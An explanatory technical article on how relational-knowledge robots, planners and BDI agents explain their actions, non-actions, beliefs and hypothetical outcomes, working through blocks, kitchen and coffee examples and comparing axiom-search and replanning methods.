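# How AI agents explain their decisions, beliefs and hypothetical outcomes from relational knowledge

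## Relational knowledge and the questions an agent can answer from it

A person watching a robot arrange blocks on a table may ask why it picked up the blue block when its task was to fetch the orange one, or why it did not take the orange one straight away. They may also ask why it believes that a stack is unstable, or what would happen if somebody rolled a ball into it. Some agents, including robots and programs that act only in software, can answer such questions from the same knowledge that they use to plan. They store that knowledge as explicit statements about objects, the relations between objects, and the rules by which actions change those relations, which is usually called a relational representation. An explanation drawn from it names the objects and relations that mattered, as in "the orange block was below the blue block".

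Work on such explanations draws on logic programming and automated planning (the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal). It long predates the current concern with opaque machine-learned models. In the early 1970s, a program could already answer "why?" questions about toy blocks.

Mota and Sridharan (2020), in *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, built a recent system of this kind for a Baxter, a robot that moves cubes, balls and other small objects around a tabletop and answers questions about what it did. A cut-down version of one of their scenes will serve as the running example. An orange block lies below a blue block. The goal is to pick up the orange block, and the robot's plan has three actions, numbered by time step from zero:

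```
step 0:  pickup(blue)
step 1:  putdown(blue, table)
step 2:  pickup(orange)
```

### What the robot has to know

To make this plan, the robot needs a description of the scene and of how the scene can change. A single relational statement, such as below(orange, blue), is a literal, and so is its negation, ¬below(orange, blue). Some literals describe attributes that stay fixed, such as a block's size or whether its surface is flat. A fluent is a property or relation whose truth can change over time, such as which block is below another or what the robot is holding.

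The rules about change go into an action language, a small formal language for stating what actions do and when they are possible. Mota and Sridharan use one called AL_d, which has three kinds of rule, or axiom. The block example needs at least these four (capital letters stand for any object):

| Kind of axiom | Statement | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Causal law | pickup(robot, A) **causes** in_hand(robot, A) | Picking up an object puts it in the robot's hand. |
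| State constraint | above(A, B) **if** below(B, A) | If B is below A, then A is above B. |
| Executability condition | **impossible** pickup(robot, A) **if** below(A, B) | The robot cannot pick up an object that is below another. |
| Executability condition | **impossible** pickup(robot, A) **if** in_hand(robot, B) | The robot cannot pick up an object while it is holding one. |

The state constraint and the ban on lifting a covered block follow Mota and Sridharan's listing, in simpler notation. The causal law and the ban on lifting with a full hand come from Sridharan (2023), *Integrated Knowledge-based Reasoning and Data-driven Learning for Explainable Agency in Robotics*. He gives the causal law in plain English and lists the ban among the axioms that a robot learned from mismatches between the expected and observed outcomes of its actions.

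The two executability conditions together determine the length of the plan. At step 0 the robot cannot lift the orange block because the blue one is on top of it. Without the rule about covered blocks, it would plan a single action and pull the orange block out from underneath. At step 1 the orange block is clear, but the robot's hand is full. Without the rule about full hands, it would skip the middle action and try to lift the orange block while still holding the blue one.

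Four axioms are not yet a full program. The robot also needs to know that lifting a block ends the relation between it and whatever was underneath, and that putting a block down empties the hand and leaves the block on the chosen surface. It needs an inertia axiom as well, by which a fluent keeps its value from one step to the next unless something changes it. Otherwise picking up the blue block would leave the robot with no belief about where anything else on the table was. (The relation "above" is best left out of inertia and worked out afresh from "below" at each step. If it persisted by itself, the robot would go on believing that the blue block was above the orange one after carrying the blue block away.)

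None of these axioms contains any hint about which action to choose. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) cites the planning researcher Drew McDermott's maxim that a domain model should contain "axioms, not advice". The modeller describes how the domain behaves and leaves the search to a general-purpose planner. The paper presents this as an advantage for explanation, because a person can follow the model without knowing how the planner works.

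### From axioms to beliefs and plans

Mota and Sridharan's software translates the axioms into a logic program in CR-Prolog, an extension of Answer Set Prolog. The program also contains a history, which records the fluents that the robot observed to be true or false at each step and the actions it carried out. A solver then computes the program's answer sets. Each answer set is a consistent set of literals that the program supports, and it describes one way the world could be, given everything in the program. When researchers in this field write that the robot "believes" something, they mean only that the literal is in the answer set.

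Planning uses the same computation. The programmer adds the goal as a requirement and lets the solver choose actions that no executability condition forbids. Each answer set that meets the goal contains literals of the form occurs(action, step), which make up the plan, together with the fluents that hold at every step along the way. For the two blocks, leaving out negated literals and the orange block's own position on the table, it looks like this:

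| Step | Fluents in the answer set | Action in the answer set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below(orange, blue), above(blue, orange) | pickup(blue) |
| 1 | in_hand(robot, blue) | putdown(blue, table) |
| 2 | on(blue, table) | pickup(orange) |
| 3 | on(blue, table), in_hand(robot, orange) | |

A single structure holds both the plan and the beliefs, and the axioms that connect them can be inspected. To justify the first action, for example, a program can look for a literal that was true at step 0, was false at step 1, and would have blocked one of the robot's later actions.

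Answer Set Prolog has two kinds of negation. The literal ¬a means the robot believes a is false. The expression "not a", known as default negation, means only that the robot does not believe a. A literal can therefore be true, false or unknown.

The difference matters when information is missing. Mota and Sridharan's robot has an axiom against putting anything on an object with an irregular surface, such as a tennis ball. If the robot knows nothing about a new object's surface, the axiom does not apply, and the robot may put a block on it. A more cautious designer could forbid the action whenever "not has_surface(B, flat)" holds, in which case the robot would not put the block there. The correct explanation would then be that the robot did not know whether the surface was flat, and saying that the surface was irregular would be false, or at best a guess.

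Default negation also lets a programmer write rules that have exceptions. Sridharan's example is a household robot that starts from the default that books are usually in the study, with cookbooks, which are in the kitchen, as the exception. A simplified encoding takes two rules, in which the arrow means "if":

```
location(B, study)    ←  book(B), not cookbook(B)
location(B, kitchen)  ←  cookbook(B)
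```

Suppose the robot knows one fact, book(b1). We can test mechanically whether a candidate set of literals is an answer set of such a program. Assuming the candidate is right, we remove every rule that has a condition "not a" where a is in the candidate, delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, and derive everything that follows. The candidate passes if we derive exactly the same set. The candidate {book(b1), location(b1, study)} passes because it does not contain cookbook(b1), so the first rule stays and becomes "a book is in the study", which lets us derive location(b1, study) from book(b1).

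If we add the fact cookbook(b1), every candidate must contain it, so the test removes the first rule. The second rule then applies, and in the only answer set the book is in the kitchen. The new fact has led the robot to give up a belief, without anyone having to find and delete it.

Logicians call this non-monotonic reasoning because a new premise can remove a conclusion, which cannot happen in classical logic. CR-Prolog adds consistency-restoring rules, which the solver may use only when the program would otherwise have no answer set. In Sridharan's example, the default is that books are usually in the library and, if not there, in the office. If the robot looks in the library and does not see a book, the observation contradicts the default, and a consistency-restoring rule lets the solver set the default aside for that book.

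"I went to the kitchen because cups are usually there" accurately explains a decision even when the cup is somewhere else. Perception is more of a problem. Sridharan's robot turns camera data into logical statements once their probability is high enough, and the program then receives below(orange, blue) without that probability. An explanation that cites the statement will therefore use the same words whether the statement is true or false.

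### Explainable agency

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, gave the name "explainable agency" to an agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning that produced them. They were thinking of agents that receive instructions, carry them out over an extended period with little interaction, and answer for their conduct afterwards, such as a military robot in a debriefing. They considered this far harder than explaining individual choices as they arise, which is the task of a recommender system. On their account it requires four abilities:

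- The agent can explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered, its reasons for preferring one of them, and what it expected from each.
- It can report the actions it executed, in more or less detail as appropriate, and relate them to its inferences, goals and plans.
- It can explain how events diverged from the plan and how it adapted. On request it can also propose what would have been better in hindsight, or discuss what it would have done in other situations.
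- It can put its reasons in terms that people find familiar, such as beliefs, goals and activities.

In 2017, Langley and colleagues knew of no system that met all four requirements. They argued that an agent would need an understandable representation of its domain, an episodic memory that stores states, options and reasons, and a way to retrieve the relevant part of that memory when asked a question.

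In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) shortened the definition and made it stricter. An agent exhibits explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request. These reasons must offer genuine insight into why the agent acted, so plausible rationalisations composed afterwards do not count. Langley concludes that opaque policies induced from large training sets will not suffice. His definition stipulates what should qualify as an explanation, but leaves open whether listeners can tell an agent's actual reasons from a rationalisation.

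The block robot meets the stricter definition fairly well, but its answer set contains only the plan the solver chose, not the options it tried and rejected. When somebody asks why the robot did not lift the orange block immediately, the program uses the axioms to work out what prevented it. The rule it finds did constrain the original search, so the answer is more than a rationalisation, but it is still a reconstruction rather than the record that Langley and colleagues asked for.

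*Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice* distinguishes explainable agency from interpretable machine learning, which offers insight into a learned model and its decisions, typically for a machine-learning expert. Explainable agency involves a broader set of techniques and a broader audience that includes end users. According to the same source, studies with human subjects are the best way to evaluate it.

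Suppose that a neural network judges from a photograph of the block table whether a stack is stable. Analysts can examine the network's weights or compute a heatmap of the image regions that most affected the output, and the heatmap might well highlight the blue cube. It would not show which property of the cube matters, or the rule that makes it matter. When a person asks Sridharan's robot why it did not put the orange cube on the blue one, it answers "Because the blue cube is small". This answer names the property and relies on an unstated default that the robot has learned, which is that a structure with a large object on a small one is typically unstable.

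### Early systems

The best-known early example, also involving blocks, is SHRDLU, which Winograd (1973) describes in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*. The program moved simulated blocks with a simulated arm and discussed its actions in English. When the user asked why it had picked up a green pyramid, it answered "to get rid of it". As the user kept asking why, it gave the reasons as clearing the red cube, then putting that cube on a green one, then building the stack, and finally "because you asked me to". SHRDLU drew these answers from a record of its goals. To grasp one block while holding another, it set up the subgoal of getting rid of the held block, which in turn called a routine for putting it on the table, and so on down to moving the hand. It answered a "why" question with the goal one level up and a "how" question with the subgoals directly below. But it could not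 inspect the programs that defined its abilities, so when the user asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid and the scene held no example, it replied that it did not know. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on infections, kept its knowledge in separate if-then rules, which it could display. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, expected experts and non-experts alike to accept such a program more readily if it could explain its actions. A physician could reply to one of MYCIN's questions with WHY, meaning "why do you want this information?", and see the rule under consideration and the conclusion it bore on. HOW showed the rules behind a conclusion.

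*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a system that answered questions on behalf of a simulated fighter pilot after its missions. Johnson considered it unhelpful to list the rules that had fired, because they contain too much implementation detail and a typical run fired more than 6,000 of them. Debrief instead recalled the situation in which the pilot had made a decision, reran the decision, and then removed facts from the situation one at a time to find out which removals changed the outcome. It gave those facts as the explanation. Explaining a decision to start using weapons took seven reruns on altered situations. Johnson reports that US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried the system found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's performance, but he gives no scores. The pilots also kept asking about the beliefs that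 Debrief cited, so he added a question type for beliefs. Debrief could miss a reason when that reason was the absence of something, because the underlying architecture could not always trace such conditions. Programmers had to enter an explicit "unknown" value to get round this. (In Answer Set Prolog the absence is written into the rule, as "not a".) Langley later complained that Debrief and a similar military system linked actions to objectives without stating why some activities were preferable to others.

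### The questions

Fox and colleagues list six questions that a planner should be able to answer: why it did something, why it did not do something else that the questioner would have done, why its proposal is more efficient, safer or cheaper than an alternative, why it cannot do something, why it needs to replan now, and why it does not need to. In their view, "Because it got me closer to the goal" is not an adequate answer, since it states the obvious and the questioner wants to learn something that the system presumably knows. For an action early in a long plan, it may be enough to name the later action that it makes possible. Comparing a plan with an alternative requires a measure, and the planner and the questioner may be using different ones (a longer plan can be cheaper). The hardest case is when no plan exists, because the proof may be an exhaustive search that nobody can condense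 into a short argument.

The wording of a question does not always show which of these it is. "Why did you pick up the blue block?" may be a request for the purpose of the action, or it may mean "I would have gone straight for the orange one". The alternative the questioner has in mind is called the foil. According to the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), every question about a plan has a foil, stated or not. For "Why this plan?", the foil is all other plans, and for "Why is this action not in the plan?", it is all plans that contain the action. The survey defines a successful explanation as one that lets the questioner verify that the planner's method would not produce the foil, or that the foil is equivalent to or worse than the chosen plan.

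Mota and Sridharan's robot handles requests to describe a plan, to justify an action, to say why it did not take some other action, and to justify a belief. They credit the first three to Fox and colleagues, although a plain request to describe the plan is not among the six. Setting description aside, and adding hypothetical events, gives four types of question:

| Question | On the block table | Related questions in Fox and colleagues |
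|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | Why did you pick up the blue block at step 0? | Why did you do that? |
| Why not that one? | Why did you not pick up the orange block at step 0? | Why not something else? Why is your way better? Why can't you do that? |
| Why this belief? | Why do you believe that the blue block is above the orange one? | Why replan, or not replan, now? (in part, since both turn on whether what the plan relied on still holds) |
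| What if? | What would happen if somebody rolled the ball? | |

The last type has no counterpart among the six, but it overlaps with the third ability listed by Langley and colleagues, which includes accounting for situations that did not arise. Sridharan's robot answers the question about the ball with "The structure of blocks would be unstable". Nobody has rolled the ball, so the robot has to derive the outcome by applying its axioms to the imagined event, which Sridharan calls mental simulation.

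## Why the agent did one action and not another

Mota and Sridharan's program answers "Why did you pick up the blue block?" by checking what the robot did afterwards, on the assumption that an early action in a plan is usually there to remove an obstacle to a later one. The program can look up the obstacle in the executability conditions and the answer set, without searching for a plan again.

### Finding the obstacle that an action removed

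Given the question "Why action X at step I?", the program does the following:

1. Take every action in the plan that comes after step I.
2. For each of these actions, find the executability conditions that could forbid it, and fill in the objects involved.
3. Keep the literals in those conditions that were true at step I and no longer true at step I+1.
4. Pair each remaining literal with the later action that it would have blocked, and put the pair into a sentence template.

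In the running example, the last action is picking up the orange block. Two executability conditions can forbid it, one about covered blocks and one about full hands. The answer set gives these values for the relevant literals:

| Literal that would block pickup(orange) | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below(orange, blue) | true | false | false |
| in_hand(robot, blue) | false | true | false |

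To explain the action at step 0, the program compares the first two columns. The only literal that goes from true to false is below(orange, blue), so the robot replies that it had to pick up the orange block and the orange block was below the blue one. To explain the action at step 1, the program compares the second and third columns. Here in_hand(robot, blue) goes from true to false, so the robot replies that it had to pick up the orange block and was holding the blue one.

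The second answer explains why the robot let go of the blue block, but not why it chose the table. Putting the block on any other flat surface would also have emptied the robot's hand, so the answer would have been identical.

*Explainable Reasoning and Learning in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2026) describes a version of this procedure for an agent in a simulated home. The agent prepares breakfast alongside a simulated person it has never worked with and cannot communicate with. When somebody asked why it had looked for a slice of bread, it replied that it had not found the bread yet and wanted to grab it in the next step. The obstacle here came from a rule that the agent cannot grab an object before finding it.

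The paper's text describes a search through the actions "immediately after" the one in question, but its pseudocode searches all later actions. The block example shows why the search should include them all. The action immediately after picking up the blue block is putting it down, so a search that stopped there would never reach the orange block. At best, it would find the rule that the robot cannot put down something it is not holding, and the robot would answer that it picked up the blue block in order to put it down.

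Considering all later actions can produce several reasons, some better than others. In one of Sridharan's examples, the robot had to place a yellow cylinder on a green cube and began by lifting a green mug. The cylinder and a red cube were both below the mug, and the plan moved them later, so the printed pseudocode would return two reasons. The robot gave only the one about the cylinder, although the pseudocode has no step for choosing between them. That reason is closer to the goal and probably the one a listener would prefer.

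The search can also stop well before it reaches the goal. Dodampegama and Sridharan's *Explanation and Knowledge Acquisition in Ad Hoc Teamwork* describes an earlier agent that guards a fort in a simulated game. The agent planned to move four cells along a row and then shoot an attacker. It explained the fourth move by saying that the attacker had been out of range and that it wanted to shoot in the next step. But the attacker was still out of range after the first move, so the shot does not explain that move. The reason has to come from the rule that a guard can move only to a nearby cell, and the agent would answer that it needed to reach the first cell to get to the second. A listener who wants to hear about the attacker has to keep asking why, much as SHRDLU's user did.

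A more serious problem arises when somebody else is acting at the same time. The program checks that a literal changed between steps I and I+1, but not that the action at step I changed it. This is mostly safe on Mota and Sridharan's table, where only the robot moves things, but not in the kitchen, where a person also acts. One of the kitchen rules forbids taking an object out of an appliance with a closed door. Suppose the agent switches on the stove while the person opens the microwave, and the agent then takes a cake out of the microwave. Because the microwave door opened during the same step, the agent would say it switched on the stove because the microwave was closed and it wanted the cake. The program could avoid this by keeping only the changes that follow from the action under a causal law, either directly or through a state constraint.

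### The last action, and a goal with two parts

Picking up the orange block at step 2 was the robot's last action, so when somebody asks why it did so, the search has no later action to examine. Mota and Sridharan give no rule for this case. In *Explainable Agency in Ad hoc Collaboration between Humans and Embodied AI*, Dodampegama and Sridharan add a simple rule under which the agent cites its goal. The block robot would answer that its goal was to pick up the orange block.

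When an action works only under certain conditions, the longer 2026 algorithm also looks for why those conditions held. For example, a household robot's last action might be to switch on a lamp. The causal law for that action might be that the switch lights the lamp if the lamp has power, and a state constraint might be that a lamp has power if somebody has plugged it in. The algorithm finds the condition in the causal law, looks for a state constraint that established it, and cites both along with the goal. The robot would answer that it wanted the lamp on, and that the lamp had power because it was plugged in.

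Both versions cite the goal only for the last action, which causes trouble as soon as the goal has two parts. Suppose that a robot is holding a cup, and that it must finish with the cup on the table and a ball in its hand. The shortest plan is:

```
step 0:  putdown(cup, table)
step 1:  pickup(ball)
```

Someone asks why the robot put the cup on the table. Putting down the cup was not the last action, so the 2026 algorithm, as printed, looks for an obstacle to picking up the ball. It finds in_hand(robot, cup), which was true at step 0 and false at step 1. The robot answers that it had to pick up the ball and was holding the cup. This answer is true, but it omits that the robot had also been told to put the cup on the table.

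Because the explanation omits the goal, a listener will conclude that a full hand was the only reason, and that a robot that could hold two things would have kept the cup. But if we delete the rule about full hands, the robot still puts the cup on the table, because the goal requires it. The algorithm then finds no obstacle, so it gives no reason. A robot that can hold two things might also pick up the ball before putting down the cup, in which case the algorithm would cite the goal. So whether the explanation includes the goal depends on the order of the two actions, even though the robot puts the cup on the table for the same reason in either order.

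Some actions serve the goal without achieving it directly or removing an obstacle. In the kitchen, food becomes hot if it is in an appliance that is switched on, and no listed rule forbids switching on an empty microwave. If the agent puts a cake in the microwave and then switches the microwave on, the first action is needed to heat the cake. But the search finds no reason for the first action, because it removes no obstacle to the second.

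Working backwards from the goal should cover both cases. For each literal in the goal, the program would find the action or state constraint that made it true, then do the same for the conditions that action or constraint depended on. Putting down the cup would then have two reasons, and putting the cake in the microwave would have one.

### Finding the rule that forbade an action

"Why not action X at step I?" is easier to answer, at least when some rule forbids X. The program finds the executability conditions for X and checks whether the answer set satisfies any of them at step I. If so, the literals in that condition are the explanation. For example, the robot did not pick up the orange block at step 0 because the orange block was below the blue block. It did not pick up the orange block at step 1 because the robot was holding the blue block.

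Mota and Sridharan's own example involves a tennis ball on the same table. At step 1 the robot put the blue block on the table, and somebody asks why it did not put it on the ball. The program finds the rule about irregular surfaces:

```
impossible putdown(robot, A, B)  if  has_surface(B, irregular)
```

The answer set contains has_surface(ball, irregular), so the robot replies "Because the tennis ball has an irregular surface".

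Here, "impossible" can mean that the agent is unable to do something or that a rule forbids it. A robot with one gripper cannot pick up a second block while holding the first. It can put a block on a tennis ball, but the block will probably fall off. The robot has a separate statement that a stack on an irregular surface is unstable, but the search stops at the executability condition, so the answer does not mention stability. In the kitchen, the agent explained that it had not looked for a water glass because it predicted that the person would find it. It could have looked too, but the rule is there to avoid duplicated work. A listener may want to know whether the agent was unable to act or was following a policy. The agent cannot tell them unless the programmer has recorded which kind of rule it is.

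(The tennis ball also exposes a probable slip in Sridharan's pseudocode. For "why not" questions, it keeps only literals that are true at step I and not at step I+1, which is the test for "why" questions. A tennis ball's surface never changes, so the program as printed would discard the right answer. The accompanying prose has no such restriction, nor does the 2026 pseudocode.)

A rule can forbid an action without being the reason the agent did not choose it. Mota and Sridharan describe a robot that, when asked why it had not picked up a toy pig, answered "Because the pig is not related to the goal". Suppose the pig is on our table too. If somebody asks why the robot did not pick it up at step 1, the robot answers that it was holding the blue block. This suggests that it would have picked up the pig if its hand had been free, but its hand was free at step 0 and it did not pick up the pig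 then either. It would be better to answer that the pig is not related to the goal, but the procedure Mota and Sridharan set out has no step that would produce this answer, since it checks only the executability conditions.

### When no rule forbids the action

In their longer 2026 paper, Dodampegama and Sridharan add two more tests, which the agent runs only if it finds no satisfied executability condition.

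The first looks for an unmet precondition. Suppose the lamp is unplugged and somebody asks why the robot did not switch it on. No rule forbids pressing the switch, but the causal law requires the lamp to have power, and the state constraint requires it to be plugged in to have power. The robot answers that the lamp had no power because it was not plugged in.

The algorithm goes through the state constraints that could establish that the lamp has power and reports any whose conditions are not satisfied, without checking whether the lamp already has power. This can produce a false explanation from true beliefs and correct axioms. Suppose we add a second constraint, that a lamp also has power if its battery is charged. If the lamp is unplugged but its battery is charged, the switch would work, but the algorithm still finds that the plug condition fails, and the robot replies that the lamp was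 not plugged in. Checking the precondition first, that the lamp has power, would prevent this error.

In the last test, the agent compares the cost of its own plan with the cost of a plan that includes the suggested action. If the second is higher, the agent gives both figures. In the fort game, when asked why it had not moved to a particular cell, the guard replied that the move would have raised the cost of its plan from 7 to 8. This test also covers the pig example when the robot's hand is free. The original plan has three actions, while a plan that includes picking up the pig has five, because the robot has to put the pig down again. Saying that this would have taken two more actions is accurate, but less natural than saying that the pig is not related to the goal.

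The pseudocode defines the second plan as the first plan with the suggested action added. Taken literally, this would make almost any suggestion appear to increase the plan's cost, because the plan would still include any action that the added one made unnecessary. The resulting plan might not work either. A more sensible reading is that the agent creates a new plan containing the suggested action, as the guard tried to do in the fort game.

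Even on this reading, the test gives a reason only if the new plan is less efficient. Suppose a flat green block with nothing on it is beside the stack, and someone asks why the robot did not put the blue block on the green one at step 1.

- No executability condition forbids it, because the green block is clear and flat.
- There is no unmet precondition, because putting a block down has no further conditions.
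- Both plans have three actions, so the new plan does not cost more.

The algorithm returns an empty answer when neither plan is better. Such ties are not unusual, since Sridharan points out in one of his examples that other plans would have been equally valid. The truthful answer is that the robot had no reason to prefer the table and either place would have done. The comparison already produces the information needed for that answer, but the algorithm discards it. The algorithm also returns nothing when the suggested plan would have used fewer resources, which is when the questioner most needs to know the result.

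### Replanning with the questioner's alternative

Another method comes from explainable planning. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) turn the foil (the questioner's alternative) into a constraint, add it to the planning problem, and solve the problem again. They call the modified problem an HModel and its solution an HPlan (the H stands for "hypothetical"). The explanation is the difference between the HPlan and the original plan.

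More formally, let Π be the original planning model and φ a constraint that each plan either satisfies or does not. Every plan for the restricted model, written Π × φ, is a plan for Π that satisfies φ. Adding a constraint can therefore rule out plans but cannot add new ones.

The same thing is easy to do in Answer Set Prolog. A rule with nothing to the left of the arrow eliminates any answer set that meets its conditions. To ask about the green block, we add one line:

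```
←  not occurs(putdown(blue, green), 1)
```

This leaves only plans that put the blue block on the green block at step 1. The solver then returns a three-action plan that differs from the original only in where the blue block goes. The questioner can see that the two plans are equally long, which gives a straightforward answer in the case where all three "why not" tests failed.

Krarup and colleagues work in PDDL2.1, a standard planning language that can express durations and quantities. They build the constraint into the model so an unmodified planner can solve it. Their running example is a warehouse in which two robots, Tom and Jerry, carry pallets between six shelves arranged in a ring. Jerry takes a pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6 by way of shelves 4 and 5, and the whole plan takes 20.003 units of time, which is optimal. A user thinks Jerry should not travel from shelf 4 to shelf 5.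 The constraint forbids that move, and the planner looks for the best plan without it. If Jerry still carries the pallet all the way, it has to go round the other side of the ring, which takes 16 units of travel instead of 9. The longer trip gives the user a concrete reason to accept the original route.

The user can then add another constraint, or go back and try a different one. Krarup and colleagues describe this exchange as a negotiation, which ends when the user is satisfied with an explanation or one of the plans. The user may also end it convinced that their own plan is better than any the planner produced.

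To find out what people ask, the researchers showed 15 participants videos of plans from three domains and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions. They sorted the full set as follows:

| Question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan, rather than not in it? | 75 |
| Why action A in this state, rather than action B? | 35 |
| Why is action A not in the plan? | 17 |
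| Why is A not before (or after) B? | 10 |
| Why is A outside this time window, rather than confined to it? | 6 |
| Why is A at this time, rather than earlier or later? | 6 |
| Why is A not in this time window? | 2 |
| Not contrastive, or out of scope | 17 |

Krarup and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the questions were contrastive, and that their method can address all of these. The figure depends partly on how they interpret the largest group, questions of the form "Why is A in the plan?". They take these to mean "Why is A in the plan rather than not in it?", though they can be read in other ways. They retell a story that illustrates this, about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied, "That's where the money is". His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he was a robber.

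Replanning has a clearer advantage on the 24 questions about order and timing. The procedures over answer sets analyze one action at one step, so they can find what blocked the action at that step, but not whether a different order would have worked better overall.

### What each method needs, and what it can miss

The two methods often return different kinds of answer to the same question. The table applies them to the cases above, and assumes that replanning succeeds whenever a plan exists:

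| Question | Searching the axioms | Replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you not pick up the orange block at step 0? | It was below the blue block. | No plan starts that way. |
| Why did you not put the blue block on the green one? | No reason found. | That plan is equally long. |
| Why did you not pick up the pig? (asked about step 1) | I was holding the blue block. | Any plan that includes it needs at least two more actions. |
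| Why did you put the cup on the table? | I had to pick up the ball, and I was holding the cup. | No plan reaches the goal otherwise. |

Replanning gives a better answer than the axiom search about the green block and the pig. It is less helpful about the orange block, because "no plan starts that way" doesn't identify the obstacle. The axiom search finds the obstacle without a new plan. The natural way to combine the two is to replan first, then search the axioms for the obstacle if no plan exists.

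Neither method gives the full reason in the cup example. Replanning shows that the action is necessary, but not whether this is because of the goal or the full hand. To find out, we would have to drop the requirement that the cup end up on the table and plan again. The robot would still have to put the cup down, but it could put it anywhere. Krarup and colleagues' method cannot run this test because it only adds restrictions to the problem. For the same reason, a user cannot ask it what the robot would do if it could pull the orange block out from underneath.

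An axiom search needs readable rules, a saved answer set and a particular step to examine. It takes little computation until it reaches the cost comparison, which is a limited form of replanning. Replanning needs a planner that can solve a new problem for each question, and a measure for comparing the results. Because replanning treats the planner as a black box, it also works with planners that keep no record of their beliefs. The user has to express the foil in the planner's vocabulary of actions, relations and objects, though the user's understanding of what those actions do may differ from the planner's model.

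An axiom search finds a rule that constrained the original search, but the planner may never have considered the HPlan until someone asked about it. In that case, "Your plan would take longer" is true and a good reason to prefer the original plan, but it may not be why the planner chose it.

The comparison also depends on the quality of the second plan. Many planners return the first acceptable plan they find, which may not be the best one. If such a planner finds a poor plan for the user's suggestion, the suggestion will look worse than it is. Krarup and colleagues point out that a planner may also fail to find any plan, either because it runs out of time or memory or because problems with numeric quantities are undecidable in general (no algorithm can settle every case). The agent should then say that it found no plan in the time available, because it would need a proof to say that the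 suggestion is impossible.

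## Explanations that cite goals, preferences and norms

The robot put down its cup partly because one of its goals was to have the cup on the table, but the search through its axioms missed this reason. An agent that records which goal each action serves can cite that goal, whether or not the action also removed an obstacle.

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents keep such a record. Their vocabulary comes from how people ordinarily explain each other's behaviour, which *Modelling Bushfire Evacuation Behaviours* (2019) calls a "folk psychology" approach. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are outcomes it wants to bring about, and intentions are plans it has committed to. A programmer writes the plans in advance. Each has a trigger (usually a goal), a condition for when the agent can use it, and a body of steps, which may be actions or further goals. When a goal comes up, the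 agent picks a plan whose condition it believes to be true. Mota and Sridharan's robot, by contrast, works out a new sequence of actions from its axioms.

### The goal-plan tree

A goal-plan tree shows all of an agent's plans for a goal in one diagram. In the standard example, from *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022), an agent wants coffee in an unfamiliar university building. The kitchen has free but bad coffee, and its machine needs a staff card. A colleague called Ann has a better machine in her office. A shop a few buildings away sells very good but expensive coffee.

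```
getCoffee                                    choose one
├─ if staffCardAvailable: getKitchenCoffee   do all, in order
│    ├─ getStaffCard                         choose one
│    │    ├─ if ownCard: getOwnCard
│    │    └─ if colleagueAvailable: getOthersCard
│    ├─ goto(kitchen)
│    └─ getCoffee(kitchen)
├─ if AnnInOffice: getOfficeCoffee           do all, in order
│    ├─ goto(office)
│    ├─ getPod
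│    └─ getCoffee(office)
└─ if haveMoney: getShopCoffee               do all, in order
     ├─ goto(shop)
     ├─ pay(shop)
     └─ getCoffee(shop)
```

The leaves are actions, and every other node is a goal. At a "do all" node the agent carries out every child, and at a "choose one" node it carries out one child whose condition holds. Actions have preconditions and effects. For example, getCoffee(kitchen) requires the agent to have a card and be in the kitchen.

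*Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) divides the "choose one" nodes further, because how an agent chooses affects what counts as a reason. At some nodes, the agent chooses freely among the available options. At others, either it goes through the options in a fixed order and takes the first whose condition holds, or only one option's condition can hold at a time. Both choices in the coffee tree are free.

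### Desires, beliefs and valuings

Earlier BDI explanations, such as those of Harbers and colleagues, cited beliefs and goals. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes how their program selects the relevant beliefs and goals from a log of the agent's past mental states and actions. Winikoff and his co-authors added valuings, the psychologist Bertram Malle's term for attitudes that show a liking or dislike for an action or its outcome. In the tree, a valuing means only that the agent preferred one option to another.

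To answer "Why did you do X?", the program collects factors from the following places:

- Desires are the goals above X in the tree, leaving out "choose one" nodes. "I wanted kitchen coffee" already implies "I wanted coffee", so the more general goal adds nothing.
- Beliefs include the preconditions of X and of the actions before it, except for those that an earlier step in the plan brought about. They also include the conditions on X and on the goals above it, and the failed conditions that ruled out other options at a free choice.
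- Valuings come from the free choices above X. For each option that was available but that the agent did not take, the program adds that the agent preferred the option it took.

Suppose the agent fetched its own card, went to the kitchen and got coffee. A colleague's card was also available and the agent had money, but Ann was out. When asked "Why did you get your own card?", the agent gives six factors: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was not in her office, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

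If we wrote the cup robot's task as a tree, putting down the cup would come under the goal of having the cup on the table. The robot would cite that goal whichever of its two actions came first. But it would no longer mention its full hand, because Winikoff's 2026 definition does not cover later actions. *Why Bad Coffee?* adds a factor of the form "I did this in order to be able to do that later" when an action's effect is necessary for a later action. With that version, the cup robot could give both reasons. The version also covers failures. If the agent reaches Ann's office after she has left for a meeting and then goes to the shop, it explains that it tried to get coffee from the office and failed.

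### What a foil removes

Six factors make a long answer to a question about a card. Winikoff uses the foil to filter the explanation. The answer to "Why X instead of F?" still explains X, but it can leave out anything that does not bear on the choice between X and F.

A goal above both X and F gives no reason to choose one over the other, so the program filters it out along with its condition. The exception is the closest common ancestor, the lowest node above both actions. The program keeps the failed conditions and valuings there because this is where the agent chose between X and F. The program also drops the preconditions of actions before X, assuming that someone who asks about X was not surprised by anything earlier.

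For getOwnCard and getOthersCard, the closest common ancestor is getStaffCard. The table shows what is left of the six factors, and what is left if the questioner asks about going to the shop instead (the last column is worked out here from Winikoff's definition):

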